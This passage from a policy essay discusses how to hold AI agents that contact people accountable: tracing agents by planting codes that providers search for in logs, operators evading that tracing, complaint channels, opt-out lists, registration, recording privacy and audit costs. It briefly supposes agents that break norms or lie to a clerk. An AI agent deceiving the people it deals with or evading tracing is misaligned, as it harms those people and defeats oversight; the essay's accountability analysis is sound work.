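Some agents won't comply, and *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to trace them. Someone puts a distinctive code into the conversation, such as a made-up reference number in a support message. The agent passes the code to the language model it runs on, and the company hosting the model can then search its records from a short period for the code and find the account. The paper reports almost perfect detection when the agent's operator isn't trying to evade the search. For operators who are trying to evade it, the paper uses distinctive combinations of topic and tone that the agent can't discard without losing information it needs.

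Under their proposal, only an authorised body, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, could request a search. This would be slower for the clerk, but it would stop a hotel from using searches to identify anyone who enquires anonymously.

The clerk also needs somewhere to complain. A web form and a phone number would do, as long as she doesn't need an account or have to say which norm the agent broke. While the provider investigates, it should stop that user's agent from contacting her. It should then tell her the outcome, without revealing the user's private details, and publish the number of complaints it upholds.

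Finally, people need a way to **opt out of all contact from agents**, whichever provider runs them, because a restorer who has blocked Muse may still hear from Grok Bot. The United States already has a national list of phone numbers that telemarketers may not call, and agents could check a similar list of phone numbers and email addresses before contacting anyone.

A company that owes thousands of refunds could abuse such a list to avoid being contacted about them. Private individuals and volunteers should be able to opt out of everything. Businesses should be able to opt out of requests for favours and exceptions, but they should keep one channel open for claims to money they owe and for customers who need an agent because of a disability.

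*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) suggests the milder option of having organisations deal only with registered agents. This would also give customers a verifiable record of what their agents did. Registration could work well on a website, but a guesthouse owner answering the phone can't easily check whether an agent is registered.

### Privacy, cost and agents that nobody monitors

Recording calls creates a privacy problem. A recording of Ruth's call would contain the clerk's voice and the news that Ruth's father is in hospital, though neither the clerk nor the father chose to use an agent. Some American states, including California, generally require everyone on a confidential call to consent to recording. Many users also want fewer records. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026) found that 13 of 29 AI products let users limit logs of what agents and models do.

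A provider could delete the transcript of a call after 90 days unless someone has complained, and keep dates, counts and outcomes for longer. The user shouldn't be able to delete the record during the 90 days, because it also protects the clerk. If the clerk doesn't agree to recording, the agent can keep brief notes, though these will settle fewer disputes. Counting intrudes very little on privacy, since a program can do most of it and an auditor might read only 300 cases in a million.

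Small providers may object to the cost. If a case takes ten minutes to review and a reviewer earns $30 an hour, 300 cases cost $1,500. A firm needs about that many clean cases to conclude that breaches probably make up less than 1% of its refusals, whether it has ten thousand refusals or ten million. But a small firm can do less harm, so it doesn't need as strict a limit. With 2,000 refusals a month, it could review 60 cases for $300 and, if all were clean, conclude that it probably had fewer than 100 breaches. A provider with a million refusals would need 30,000 clean cases to conclude the same, which would cost $150,000, or 15 cents a refusal.

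Agents that people run themselves are a harder problem, because no provider keeps a log or answers complaints. Warner's draft would treat someone who runs their own agent as a provider, so they would have to register before using a large platform's interface, but not before emailing a stranger. Many of these agents still use a model hosted by a company, including open-source models on rented servers, and Chocron and colleagues' method covers those. The developers of popular agent software could also build in the opt-out list and a limit on contacts. Users could remove both, but most people never change default settings, and someone whose agent accidentally spams people he knows would probably be glad of the limit.

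If an agent runs entirely on its owner's computer, the only controls left are the usual ones against nuisance calls and spam. Phone and email companies can block an account that contacts too many strangers, but they are unlikely to notice an agent that lies once to a single clerk.
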